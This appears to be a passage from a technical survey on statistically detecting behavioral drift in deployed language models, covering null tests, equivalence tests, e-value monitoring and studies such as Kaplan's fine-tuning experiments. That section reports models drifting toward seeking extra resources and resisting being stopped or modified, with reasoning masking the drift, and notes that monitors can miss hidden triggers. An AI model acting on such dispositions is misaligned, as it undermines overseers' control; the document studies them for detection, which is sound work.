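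The evidence for these cycles is limited to one problem and one model, and the analysis found no peak at exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the missing peak to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. The cycles explain about 20% of the variance in averages of ten answers, but only about 2% of the variance in single answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found almost no effect of time on whether answers were correct. A steady trend over the day explained less than an additional 0.01% of the variance for every model, and separate terms for each hour added little.

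If the cycles are real, they could easily cause a false alarm in a drift test. A tester who collected 100 answers at a cycle's highest point and 100 at its lowest would report a change about 97% of the time at α = 0.05.

### The null test

A null test compares two samples from an unchanged model, using the same probes, statistic and scoring as the real test, to measure how much the model varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares this to checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading twice.

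Null tests, which compare the unchanged model with itself, can replace the usual p-value calculation. Suppose a tester stores a reference set and collects 19 more samples over the next two weeks, while the model stays the same. Comparing each sample with the reference set gives 19 values of the test statistic. If next month's sample gives a larger value than all 19, the p-value is at most 1/20, because each of the 20 samples would be equally likely to give the largest value if the model had not changed. This works even if the answers within each sample are correlated, provided serving conditions vary next month as they did during those two weeks.

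Null comparisons can also show whether a test's ordinary p-values are reliable. At α = 0.05, about one in 20 should raise a false alarm. If four or more of 20 independent null comparisons raise one, the p-values are probably too small, since this would happen only 1.6% of the time if they were accurate. A single null comparison isn't enough to establish the normal range. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* acknowledges this limitation in its own 5.4% figure, which comes from one pair of runs.

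Two samples taken back to back are likely to share the same server load and perhaps the same hardware, so the difference between them mainly reflects the randomness of sampling. A tester who sets the cut-off from such samples on a quiet night may get a false alarm on a busy afternoon. The null samples should therefore also come from different hours and days. Some providers put the current date in a hidden system prompt, and *Dating the Model* (2026) found that this date affects benchmark results, even on questions whose answers do not depend on it.

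Comparing the two kinds of null test shows how much the serving conditions add to sampling noise. The tester can reduce this added variation by collecting the reference set and later samples at the same hours on the same weekdays. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests and compared each set of 24 with the next, so each set covered a full day. They flagged a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

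The longer the null period, the more likely the provider is to change the model during it. The tester would then count real drift as normal variation and set the cut-off too high. An outsider usually can't rule out such a change unless the provider labels its configurations reliably, as OpenAI's system_fingerprint field was designed to do.

### When answers are not independent

A permutation test that shuffles individual answers assumes that they are interchangeable if nothing has changed. Correlated answers can violate this assumption and make the p-value far too small.

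Suppose a tester writes ten questions with six paraphrases each, and replaces all the questions the next month so that the provider cannot recognize them. The model refuses either all six paraphrases of a question or none. It refuses two questions in the first month and four in the second, which gives 12 refusals among 60 answers and then 24 among 60. Shuffling the 120 answers individually between the months gives a p-value of about 0.03. But those answers come from only 20 separate questions, and shuffling whole questions, with their six answers kept together, gives a p-value of 0.63.

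Answers to paraphrases of the same question are usually only partly correlated. If each question has m paraphrases and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3.5. A sample of 180 answers to 30 questions then gives an average about as precise as 51 independent answers would, and a test that ignores the correlation has a false alarm rate of about 29% instead of the intended 5%.

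Using the same questions in both periods removes much of the problem. If the answers are otherwise independent, shuffling them separately for each paraphrase is a valid way to test whether the model has changed on those exact prompts. But the tester may want to claim that the model refuses more questions of this kind in general. In that case the uncertainty depends on the number of questions, and the usual method is a cluster bootstrap:

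1. Draw questions at random from the probe set, with replacement, until there are as many as before.
2. Keep all the answers to each question together, from both periods.
3. Recalculate the change in the refusal rate.
4. Repeat thousands of times and use the spread of the results as the margin of error.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for correlation among repeated answers to the same question and among questions about the same passage. The effect can be modest. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared research proposals in related groups, resampling whole groups widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for this correction that adapts to the strength of the correlation.

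Answers to requests served together can also be correlated. Suppose a tester sends a borderline input 20 times at once in January and 20 times at once in March, at temperature zero. If each set runs in a single batch, its answers will probably all be the same, because most kernels treat every position in a batch alike. Rounding might tip the answers to "yes" in January's batch and "no" in March's. A permutation test on the 40 answers would then give a p-value of about one in 69 billion, although the model hasn't changed and the tester has observed only two batches.

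To account for variation between sessions, testers can spread requests over many sessions and shuffle whole sessions in a permutation test. With three sessions in each period, a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, but with four it can give 0.029. These steps matter most for log probabilities and for inputs near the border between two outputs. For text sampled at ordinary temperatures, shifts from rounding are usually tiny compared with the randomness of sampling, and a test on a few hundred answers is unlikely to detect them.

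### What counts as unchanged

Researchers disagree about whether a drift test should report a permanent change in hardware or serving software. Chauvin and colleagues, who count every systematic difference as drift, want providers to disclose such changes. Leshin and colleagues also want their monitor to detect changes in hardware, kernels and request routing. In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

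One argument for this strict view is that numerical differences can be harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences early in a reasoning model's answer can change its later reasoning and affect its accuracy. An outsider also can't tell whether an alarm comes from new hardware or new weights, so a test designed to ignore hardware changes may miss a change in weights.

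The opposite view is that a test should ignore harmless serving differences. Qin and colleagues note that a numerical mismatch is not necessarily a bug for the intended use. Some identification methods deliberately ignore small changes. Chauvin and colleagues cite LLMmap, whose prompts are meant to distinguish models despite minor modifications. The practical argument is that investigating alarms takes time. If a provider changes hardware every month and the model once a year, 12 of every 13 correct alarms will be about hardware, and users may start ignoring them all.

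The strict view suits a researcher who needs to reproduce exact log probabilities, while a company that only needs its chatbot to keep answering correctly has more reason to ignore hardware changes. Null tests resolve only part of the disagreement. If a provider alternates between two types of GPU, null samples taken over several days will include both, and the tester can treat the difference between them as normal variation. A permanent move to a third type would still set off a sensitive test, even if no user could notice the change.

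## Telling changes that matter from changes that do not

A drift test can raise no false alarms and still be little help in deciding what to do.

1. Every update to the weights, the system prompt or the serving software changes the output distribution at least slightly.
2. A test that can detect any change will detect even a tiny one if it has enough data.
3. With enough data, the test will therefore report a change after every update.
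4. A result that is the same after harmful and harmless updates does not show which kind occurred.

The first premise has exceptions, such as swapping a broken server for an identical one, but they are rare. The second holds only for statistics that are sensitive to every kind of change. In practice samples are also limited, so the verdict depends on how many answers the tester collects. Suppose an update raises a model's refusal rate from 20% to 20.5%. With 500 answers from each period, a test at α = 0.05 reports a change about 5% of the time, about as often as it would if the rate had not changed. With 100,000, it reports one 79% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report on their own computation, ran into this problem with 11,000 paired trials, enough to make an effect "far too small to matter" statistically significant.

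An alarm can justify a closer look, but a company deciding whether to roll back an update needs to know which behavior changed, by how much, and whether the change is more than it can accept.

### Behavior scores and tolerances

A behavior score is a number that rates an output for one property. Richter and colleagues define it as a function B(x, y) that maps a prompt x and an answer y to a value between 0 and 1, such as the toxicity rating from an automatic classifier. Scoring every answer turns a distribution over texts into a distribution over single numbers, so thousands of irrelevant dimensions no longer reduce the test's power.

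The tester then sets a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable distance between the old and new score distributions. The null hypothesis becomes that the distance is at most ε, rather than zero. To measure distance, Richter and colleagues use a set of small neural networks that each take a score as input. The distance is the largest difference between any network's average output on the old scores and its average output on the new ones. This measure can also detect changes that leave the average score the same. For example, if half of a model's answers used to score 0 and half 0.4, and all of them now score 0.2, the average score is unchanged, but a network whose output is high only near 0.4 now has a lower average output.

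A distance of 0.01 is hard to interpret on its own, so Richter and colleagues measured the distances that familiar changes produce. Changing the sampling settings of Llama-3 8B shifted its toxicity scores by 0.0038. They also fine-tuned the model on five groups of ordinary tasks. With the tolerance set to 0.0038, their sequential test, which the next section explains, flagged all five versions every time. Detection rates fell as they raised the tolerance to a maximum of 0.076, the distance between the original model and a version that someone had trained to refuse less. One of the five versions fine-tuned on ordinary tasks was both more toxic and further from the original than that one. Its training tasks included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes.

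For translation, the tolerance was the difference between a plain prompt and one with worked examples. A multilingual model exceeded it in nearly all runs after 100 samples. How to set tolerances for several behaviors at once is an open question. A test on typical prompts can also miss a change confined to a few unusual ones, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase.

### Showing that a change is small

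A test with a tolerance raises an alarm only on strong evidence that the change exceeds the tolerance. If there is no alarm, *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* recommends reading the result as "within tolerance" rather than "identical". But when the sample is small and the test has little power, it can easily miss a change larger than the tolerance, so the absence of an alarm does not justify concluding "within tolerance".

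Equivalence testing reverses the null hypothesis. It assumes that the change is at least as large as some margin Δ, and the data have to disprove this. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Fix Δ before collecting data.
2. Test the hypothesis that the score rose by Δ or more.
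3. Test the hypothesis that it fell by Δ or more.
4. If the data reject both at the 5% level, conclude that the change lies within ±Δ.

This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure tests each side separately at the 5% level. The table applies the procedure to a refusal rate that rises from 20% to 22% in the sample, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

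| Answers per period | 90% interval for the change, in points | Change detected at α = 0.05? | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4.7 to +8.7 | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −0.1 to +4.1 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | +1.1 to +2.9 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 answers the tester has learned almost nothing, but with 10,000 the tester can be sure that the model has changed and that the change is small. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found small but detectable differences between the two languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin. In the refusal example, a tester who expects no change needs about 1,100 answers from each period for an 80% chance of confirming that any change is under 5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many answers.

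The margin has to be based on a judgment about consequences. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results at 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one at which both tests would reject. Readers can then see how large a change could remain undetected and decide whether that is acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar figures but warns against calling them proof of equivalence. A bound computed from the data rules out larger effects, but the result is inconclusive if the bound is wider than any margin that could have been justified beforehand.

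Equivalence tests also exist for whole distributions. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) tests the hypothesis that the MMD is at least some margin θ. The test's error rates can exceed the nominal level when θ is small, because its normal approximation is inaccurate near zero. The paper also does not settle what a given θ means in practice. It is easier to set a margin for a refusal rate, since the people affected can say how many extra refusals they would accept.

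### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Choosing the wrong score can do more damage than choosing the wrong margin. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the study's first release, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, and news outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

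In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the study showed a change in behavior but no loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do with a suitable prompt, even if it doesn't do it in response to a particular one. The study's 500 test numbers were all prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score 0%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They thought neither version was checking for divisors, even though the March version listed the possible factors before skipping to a conclusion. The coding result had a similar flaw. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the output invalid as a program, and the study had not checked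 whether the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues responded with new data in a revised version. With 500 composite numbers added to the test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version, a smaller but still large drop. With the extra text removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. That test had only 50 problems, so the improvement could be chance (p is about 0.10 if the two versions' results are treated as independent). They also read eight of the March version's answers about primes, judged the logic mostly sound, and found seven of the conclusions correct. They attributed the drop in accuracy to GPT-4 becoming worse at following instructions. Asking it to think step by step raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 points but the June version's by only 0.1, because the June version ignored the request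 and gave answers averaging four characters, down from 638.

The revised figure of 84% does not settle whether the March version could recognize primes. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that spotted only those and called every other number prime would also score about 84% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, so a model could not identify theirs by the last digit, which could explain why the March version did so badly on them. GPT-4's mistaken statement in the revised paper that 4,323 is not divisible by 3 is consistent with this explanation. But the match between the two scores could be a coincidence, and the eight answers are too few to settle the question.

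In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that there was no evidence of lost capability and that users needed only slightly different prompts. They agreed with James Zou and his co-authors on the study that the behavior had changed a great deal, and they stressed that such a change can break a product as badly as a lost capability would. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. The coding scores illustrate this difficulty, because the June update was disastrous for software that runs GPT-4's code automatically but probably did no harm to a programmer who copied the code out by hand.

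### Measuring known doses of harmful advice

The GPT-4 dispute was hard to resolve partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew what had changed. Kaplan avoided this problem by causing the drift deliberately. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The reference was the version trained only on correct answers, so that any difference would come from the harmful content and not from fine-tuning itself.

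Kaplan then measured behavior with three sets of questions, or batteries. One tests whether a model declines chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. Another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two batteries has 180 probes, made up of 30 questions in six paraphrases each. The third has 35 requests that a model should refuse, taken from HarmBench, a standard collection. A separate language model sorted the answers into categories, one of which counted as aligned, meaning what a safe model should answer. The behavior score is the percentage of aligned answers.

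Kaplan states the smallest drift that each comparison would detect 80% of the time at α = 0.05. This equals 2.8 standard errors, the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 to reach it 80% of the time. On the battery about resources, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, 6.5 to 8 points when it did not, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. These figures differ because answers vary less when nearly all of them are the same. Qwen with reasoning gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and Llama 63%, which makes the variance of a single answer five times as large for Llama. Detecting a 5-point drift in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. On the HarmBench battery, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

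The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability in the comparisons that Kaplan broke down, and the classifier accounted for 2% to 16%. Even where the classifier's share was 16%, making it perfectly consistent would narrow the margin of error by only about 8%, so it makes more sense to spend money on more questions. Null tests on the resources battery gave false alarms in two of 40 comparisons, in line with expectations.

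Kaplan argues that a classifier's errors cancel if it makes the same ones before and after a change, but they cancel only partly. The classifier for medical answers recognized only 77% of harmful answers, which shrinks every measured difference by about a quarter. A later section covers judges that change over time.

An overall score would have hidden the drift. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behavior, the version trained only on harmful advice scored 2.6 points below the reference overall, well within the noise, but its score for declining extra resources had fallen by about 18 points.

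### A shift that reasoning hid

Kaplan's most striking result is for Qwen, whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The table shows Qwen's drift on the resources battery, in percentage points relative to the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
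| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from one trained on correct advice. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the model passes an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. On medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of the training data, it gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without.

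In a further experiment, a little reasoning hid most of the drift at 75% harmful advice. The drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens, although Kaplan's software usually cut the model off before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but that result is less certain. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in only six of 349 cases, so the model was apparently not concealing bad intentions.

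Kaplan suggests three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training. Reasoning also moves every version's score toward the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences, although this could not hide a gap of 30 points.

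For drift testing, the reasoning setting is part of the configuration. Operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money, and an equivalence result obtained with reasoning on does not carry over to the same model under those settings. Kaplan recommends testing both ways, but not every endpoint allows it.

The study covers only two small models and two training topics (the other was financial advice), and most doses had only one training run. It did not test closed models, provider updates, or a model that deliberately hides drift. The questions were easy to recognize as tests. The equivalence bounds rule out large effects but do not establish equivalence by the standard of *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, because Kaplan computed them and chose the 5-point margin after the experiments. The comparisons with reasoning on also ran on different servers, and server differences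 alone moved scores by up to 3 points. The null result at 75% is therefore less precise than its interval suggests, but a drift of 30 points would still have been obvious.

### How many answers a rare behavior needs

Studies of fine-tuned open models often find misaligned answers in fewer than 1% of cases. Suppose the rate is 0.4% before an update and 0.9% after it. The number of independent answers needed from each version is

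n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power. The bracket is 0.003984 + 0.008919 = 0.0129 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 4,050. The tester should then see about 16 misaligned answers from the old version and 36 from the new one. The difference of 20 is about 2.8 times its standard deviation of 7. With 180 answers from each version, the expected counts would be 0.7 and 1.6, and no test could do much with those.

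If both rates were ten times as high, at 4% and 9%, about 380 answers would be enough. Testers can therefore greatly reduce the number of answers they need by writing questions that bring out the behavior more often, as Kaplan advises, provided that a change on those questions gives evidence about ordinary use.

The figure of 4,050 holds only if the answers are independent. In Kaplan's data, correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three, which could raise the requirement to about 12,000. Kaplan also notes that a well-known misalignment evaluation has only eight questions, so its effective sample size for general claims is eight, no matter how many answers the researchers collect.

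A tester can still bound the rate of a behavior that never appears in the sample. If none of n independent answers is harmful, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Zero harmful answers out of 300 therefore rules out rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% requires about 3,000 answers with none harmful.

### Finding changes that nobody thought to score

A behavior score can detect only the changes its designer anticipated. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses software to propose behavioral differences in plain language and then tests them.

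1. Group the prompts by topic and collect answers to each from the original and the modified model.
2. Divide the prompts in each group into two parts.
3. Show a language model 20 pairs of answers from one part and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
4. Give that description to a second language model, along with single answers from the other part. Without knowing which model wrote an answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original.
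5. Test whether answers from the original really do get higher scores.

As with a trained classifier, the test has to use separate answers, because a fluent model can always describe some difference between two samples, even one due to chance. The method tests up to 135 descriptions at once, so Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than a Bonferroni correction and limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted descriptions to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 · i/135, where i is its rank, and accepts every description up to that point.

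To check their method, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas. In every run, the method produced at least one accurate description of the persona from prompts about other topics. They then examined three real modifications with 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. A Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 differed from the original in 108 of the groups, on average. A model with ten edited facts differed in 41. One edit concerned the capital of Albania, and the model now tended to digress into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. A standard test of the same traits, based on whether the next token was "yes" or "no", showed almost no shift.

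The third model had been trained to forget Harry Potter, and the method confirmed no differences on these prompts. When the prompts were the openings of Wikipedia sentences, it confirmed about 10 of 50 differences, mostly toward vaguer, blanker or less accurate completions. These differences were slight, with an average AUC of 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5.

Generating and testing a description costs about nine cents, so Pope and colleagues recommend the method for auditing an update afterward, not for continuous monitoring. The method can miss rare failures and any behavior the prompts do not bring out. A confirmed description may also combine several claims, some of them wrong, because it only has to help tell the models apart. With enough data, this method too will confirm differences that do not matter. A tester who finds a worrying difference can turn it into a behavior score,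 set a tolerance, and measure the score on new answers.

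## Repeated testing without accumulating false alarms

Monitoring an endpoint means running the same test repeatedly, and each run is another chance for a false alarm. Even if the model never changes, thirty independent daily tests at α = 0.05 have a 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Hourly tests would raise about 438 false alarms a year.

If the tester plans exactly 30 tests, a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, keeps the total probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. The stricter cut-off reduces power. A daily test that would detect a given update 80% of the time at α = 0.05 would detect it only about 37% of the time at 0.0017. For a year of hourly tests, the cut-off falls to about 0.000006, and a permutation test would need about 175,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. Monitoring also often has no planned end, so the tester doesn't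 know how many tests to divide by.

Repeatedly testing a moving window of recent data also accumulates false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied a language model that grades other models' answers. The grader repeatedly rescored a fixed set of items that people had already rated. After each new score, a standard test compared the recent average with the baseline at α = 0.05. The grader had not changed, but the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

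### One reference set, many tests

The 79% figure assumes the tests are independent, but testers usually compare every new sample with the same reference set. If that set is unrepresentative by chance, it skews all the tests.

Suppose each test compares the average score of a stored reference set of answers with that of an equally large new sample. About one reference set in 22 has an average at least two standard errors from the model's true average. If the reference average is off by two standard errors, each later test has a false alarm rate of 22% instead of the intended 5%, so a month of daily tests raises six or seven false alarms on average. If the reference average is exactly right, the rate is only 0.6%.

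Averaged over all possible reference sets, the false alarm rate is still 5% per test, and the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 tests is about 51%, lower than for independent tests. But the false alarms cluster, so a second alarm is weak confirmation of the first. A larger reference set reduces the problem. If it is ten times the size of each new sample, a reference estimate that is off by two standard errors raises the false alarm rate only to about 8%.

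The Bonferroni correction remains valid when tests share a reference set because it does not require the tests to be independent. Methods that multiply evidence from successive tests are more vulnerable to dependence between them.

### Testing by betting

A sequential test can treat evidence as winnings from a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each new batch of answers, bets that the endpoint differs from the reference. Each result multiplies the wealth by some factor. If nothing has changed, the bets must be fair or unfavorable, so the expected factor, given everything seen so far, must be at most 1. Such a factor is an e-value, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1.

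The running wealth W is an e-process. According to Wang (2023), in *A tiny review on e-values and e-processes*, this means that its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, even if the tester chooses that moment by looking at the data. Ville's inequality then limits how often an unchanged model can make the tester rich:

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose α = 0.05 and the tester stops as soon as wealth reaches 20. If this happens with probability p, the expected wealth at stopping is at least 20p. That expected wealth cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check after every answer, reject the null hypothesis once wealth reaches 1/α, and keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below α. *E-values* (2019) explains that the reciprocal of the highest wealth so far is also a p-value that remains valid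 whenever the tester stops.

For example, suppose the reference model refuses 40% of a set of borderline requests and the endpoint now refuses 50%. The tester collects one fresh answer from each model for every request and bets as follows.

- If only the endpoint refuses, which happens for 30% of requests, wealth rises by 20%.
- If only the reference model refuses, which happens for 20%, wealth falls by 20%.
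- If both refuse or both answer, wealth stays the same.

If the endpoint still refused 40% of requests, the bet would be fair, because a gain and a loss would be equally likely. With the change, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.3 ln 1.2 + 0.2 ln 0.8, or about 0.01 per request. Wealth has to reach 20, whose logarithm is about 3, so detection takes about 300 requests on average.

Half of the runs finish within about 240 requests, but one in ten takes more than 600. The betting test needs about 450 requests for an 80% chance of detecting this change, while a one-sided test with a sample size fixed in advance needs about 300. The betting test needs more because it allows the tester to check at any time. The example uses the best possible bet, which a real tester would have to learn from the data.

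### Learning how to bet

Richter and colleagues train a small neural network φ to place the bets on behavior scores. Its output lies between −q and q, for some q below 1/2. With tolerance ε, their test works as follows.

1. Start with a wealth of 1 and an untrained network.
2. Send the next prompt to both the reference model and the endpoint, and score the answers. Call the scores b and b′.
3. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).
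4. If wealth has reached 1/α, report a change and stop.
5. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far to maximize the average of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)), and return to step 2.

The limit on φ keeps the factor in step 3 positive. The order of the steps also matters because the network's bet must be on scores it has not yet trained on, just as a classifier must be tested on data it was not trained on.

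Dividing by exp(ε) allows for changes within the tolerance. If the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε, any allowed network's average output on the old scores exceeds its average on the new scores by at most ε. The numerator in step 3 therefore has an expected value of at most 1 + ε. Since exp(ε) is at least 1 + ε, the expected factor is at most 1 and Ville's inequality applies.

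Richter and colleagues define an e-process by its expected wealth at fixed times, but that condition is too weak to guarantee Ville's inequality. Their test still satisfies the stronger condition needed, because the network sets each bet before the next answers arrive.

Their claim about power, that the best network can make wealth grow whenever the distance exceeds the tolerance, is not always true when ε is above zero. In the refusal example, if q is 0.4, the distance between the two score distributions is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The best bet increases the logarithm of wealth by only 0.01 per request, and a tolerance of 0.02 subtracts 0.02. Wealth therefore tends to shrink, and the test will usually miss a change four times as large as the tolerance, however long it runs. This does not affect the false alarm guarantee.

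The algorithm also needs a fresh reference answer for every prompt. A development team can generate these from its earlier model, and a regulator can generate them from the certified version if it is still available. Someone with only stored answers can use each one only once, because after that the network may have learned how that answer differs from the average. At 100 prompts a day, 3,000 stored answers would last 30 days.

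### Toxicity and translation

To test the method with no tolerance, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved ten versions of each model during fine-tuning and compared each version's toxicity with the original's, using up to 2,000 prompts per run and 48 runs per version. The test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more.

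When they compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In another comparison, they checked for a change after every 25 prompts. The betting test raised one false alarm in 72 runs, and a repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two sets of numbers, raised four. The difference could easily be chance. Li's experiment provides stronger evidence. Over the same set of runs, an e-process at α = 0.1 raised false alarms in 3% and the repeated standard test in 75%.

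In the tolerance experiments, the test appeared to raise too many false alarms for one model, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3 8B. At two tolerances above the model's estimated distance from the original, the test reported a change in three of 24 runs. This could be chance, because a true rate of 5% would produce three or more false alarms about 12% of the time. The distance estimate could also have been too low, since Richter and colleagues found that their estimates for heavily altered models kept rising as they added training data.

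In the translation experiment, the multilingual Aya-23-8B exceeded the tolerance. It scored 0.30 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, while Llama-3 8B scored 0.17 with a plain prompt and 0.18 with worked examples. A comparison of the larger Llama-3 70B and Aya-23-35B produced no alarms in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Adding worked examples raised Llama-3 70B's score from 0.08 to 0.12, about the same as Aya-23-35B's. This change of prompt again determined the tolerance, which was probably wide enough to cover the difference between the models.

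### Stability Monitor

Stability Monitor, built by Leshin and colleagues, accumulates evidence from ordinary permutation tests. It takes a "fingerprint" of an endpoint by sending 800 requests, each with a few tokens, and embedding the answers. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint and computes its energy distance from a baseline fingerprint, F₀. It uses a permutation test to turn this distance into a p-value, then combines the p-values so far using e-values. If the combined evidence passes a threshold, it reports a change and adopts the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

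Wang gives several formulas for converting a p-value into an e-value, including e = 1/√p − 1. With this formula, p-values of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.5 become e-values of 9, 1 and 0.41. The conversion loses evidence, because an e-value of 9 by itself guarantees only a p-value of 1/9. At a threshold of 20, a single fingerprint would need a p-value of about 0.0023 or less to raise an alarm. Leshin and colleagues do not specify their formula or threshold.

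In controlled tests, they ran models on their own server, took hourly fingerprints, and then changed one thing at a time. Stability Monitor detected four kinds of change on the next fingerprint:

- a switch from a Qwen model to a Llama model
- an upgrade from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B
- a switch of serving software from vLLM to Transformers
- a reduction in the precision of Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits

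Detecting a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. The system reported each change once and then remained stable against the new baseline. But it collected only a few fingerprints before each change, too few to measure a false alarm rate.

### Whether a shared baseline breaks the guarantee

Whether Stability Monitor's alarms are valid depends on how it combines the e-values, which Leshin and colleagues also do not specify. Wang explains that multiplying e-values is valid if they are independent, or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. P-values that all use F₀ do not generally satisfy either condition. If F₀ is unrepresentative by chance, small p-values at the start make further small p-values more likely.

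In the earlier example with equal-sized samples, suppose the tester converts each p-value with another of Wang's formulas, e = 1/(2√p), and multiplies the results. If the baseline average is two standard errors from the true value, the product grows by about 40% per fingerprint and typically reaches 20 after about nine fingerprints. In this simplified model, about 16% of baselines are far enough off that the product keeps growing until it raises a false alarm, even though the endpoint never changes. The numbers would differ for energy distance in many dimensions, but the comparisons would still share the sampling error in F₀.

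*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a similar problem in outlier detection, where many new data points get their p-values from the same reference set. With n reference points, the correlation between any two of these p-values is only 1/(n + 2). But these small correlations add up when Fisher's method combines the p-values by multiplying them. With three times as many new points as reference points, the method's false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20.5%, and for a tenth of reference sets it is at least 71.7%. The paper derives a correction for Fisher's method.

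Averaging e-values is valid under any dependence, but only for a number of tests fixed in advance. To check after every fingerprint, the tester can assign weights that add up to 1 before monitoring starts and keep a running total of the weighted e-values. The total never falls and its expected final value is at most 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. However, this method is slow. With equal weights for 30 fingerprints, the e-values have to add up to 600 for the total to reach 20, which takes 20 fingerprints even if every p-value is 0.001.

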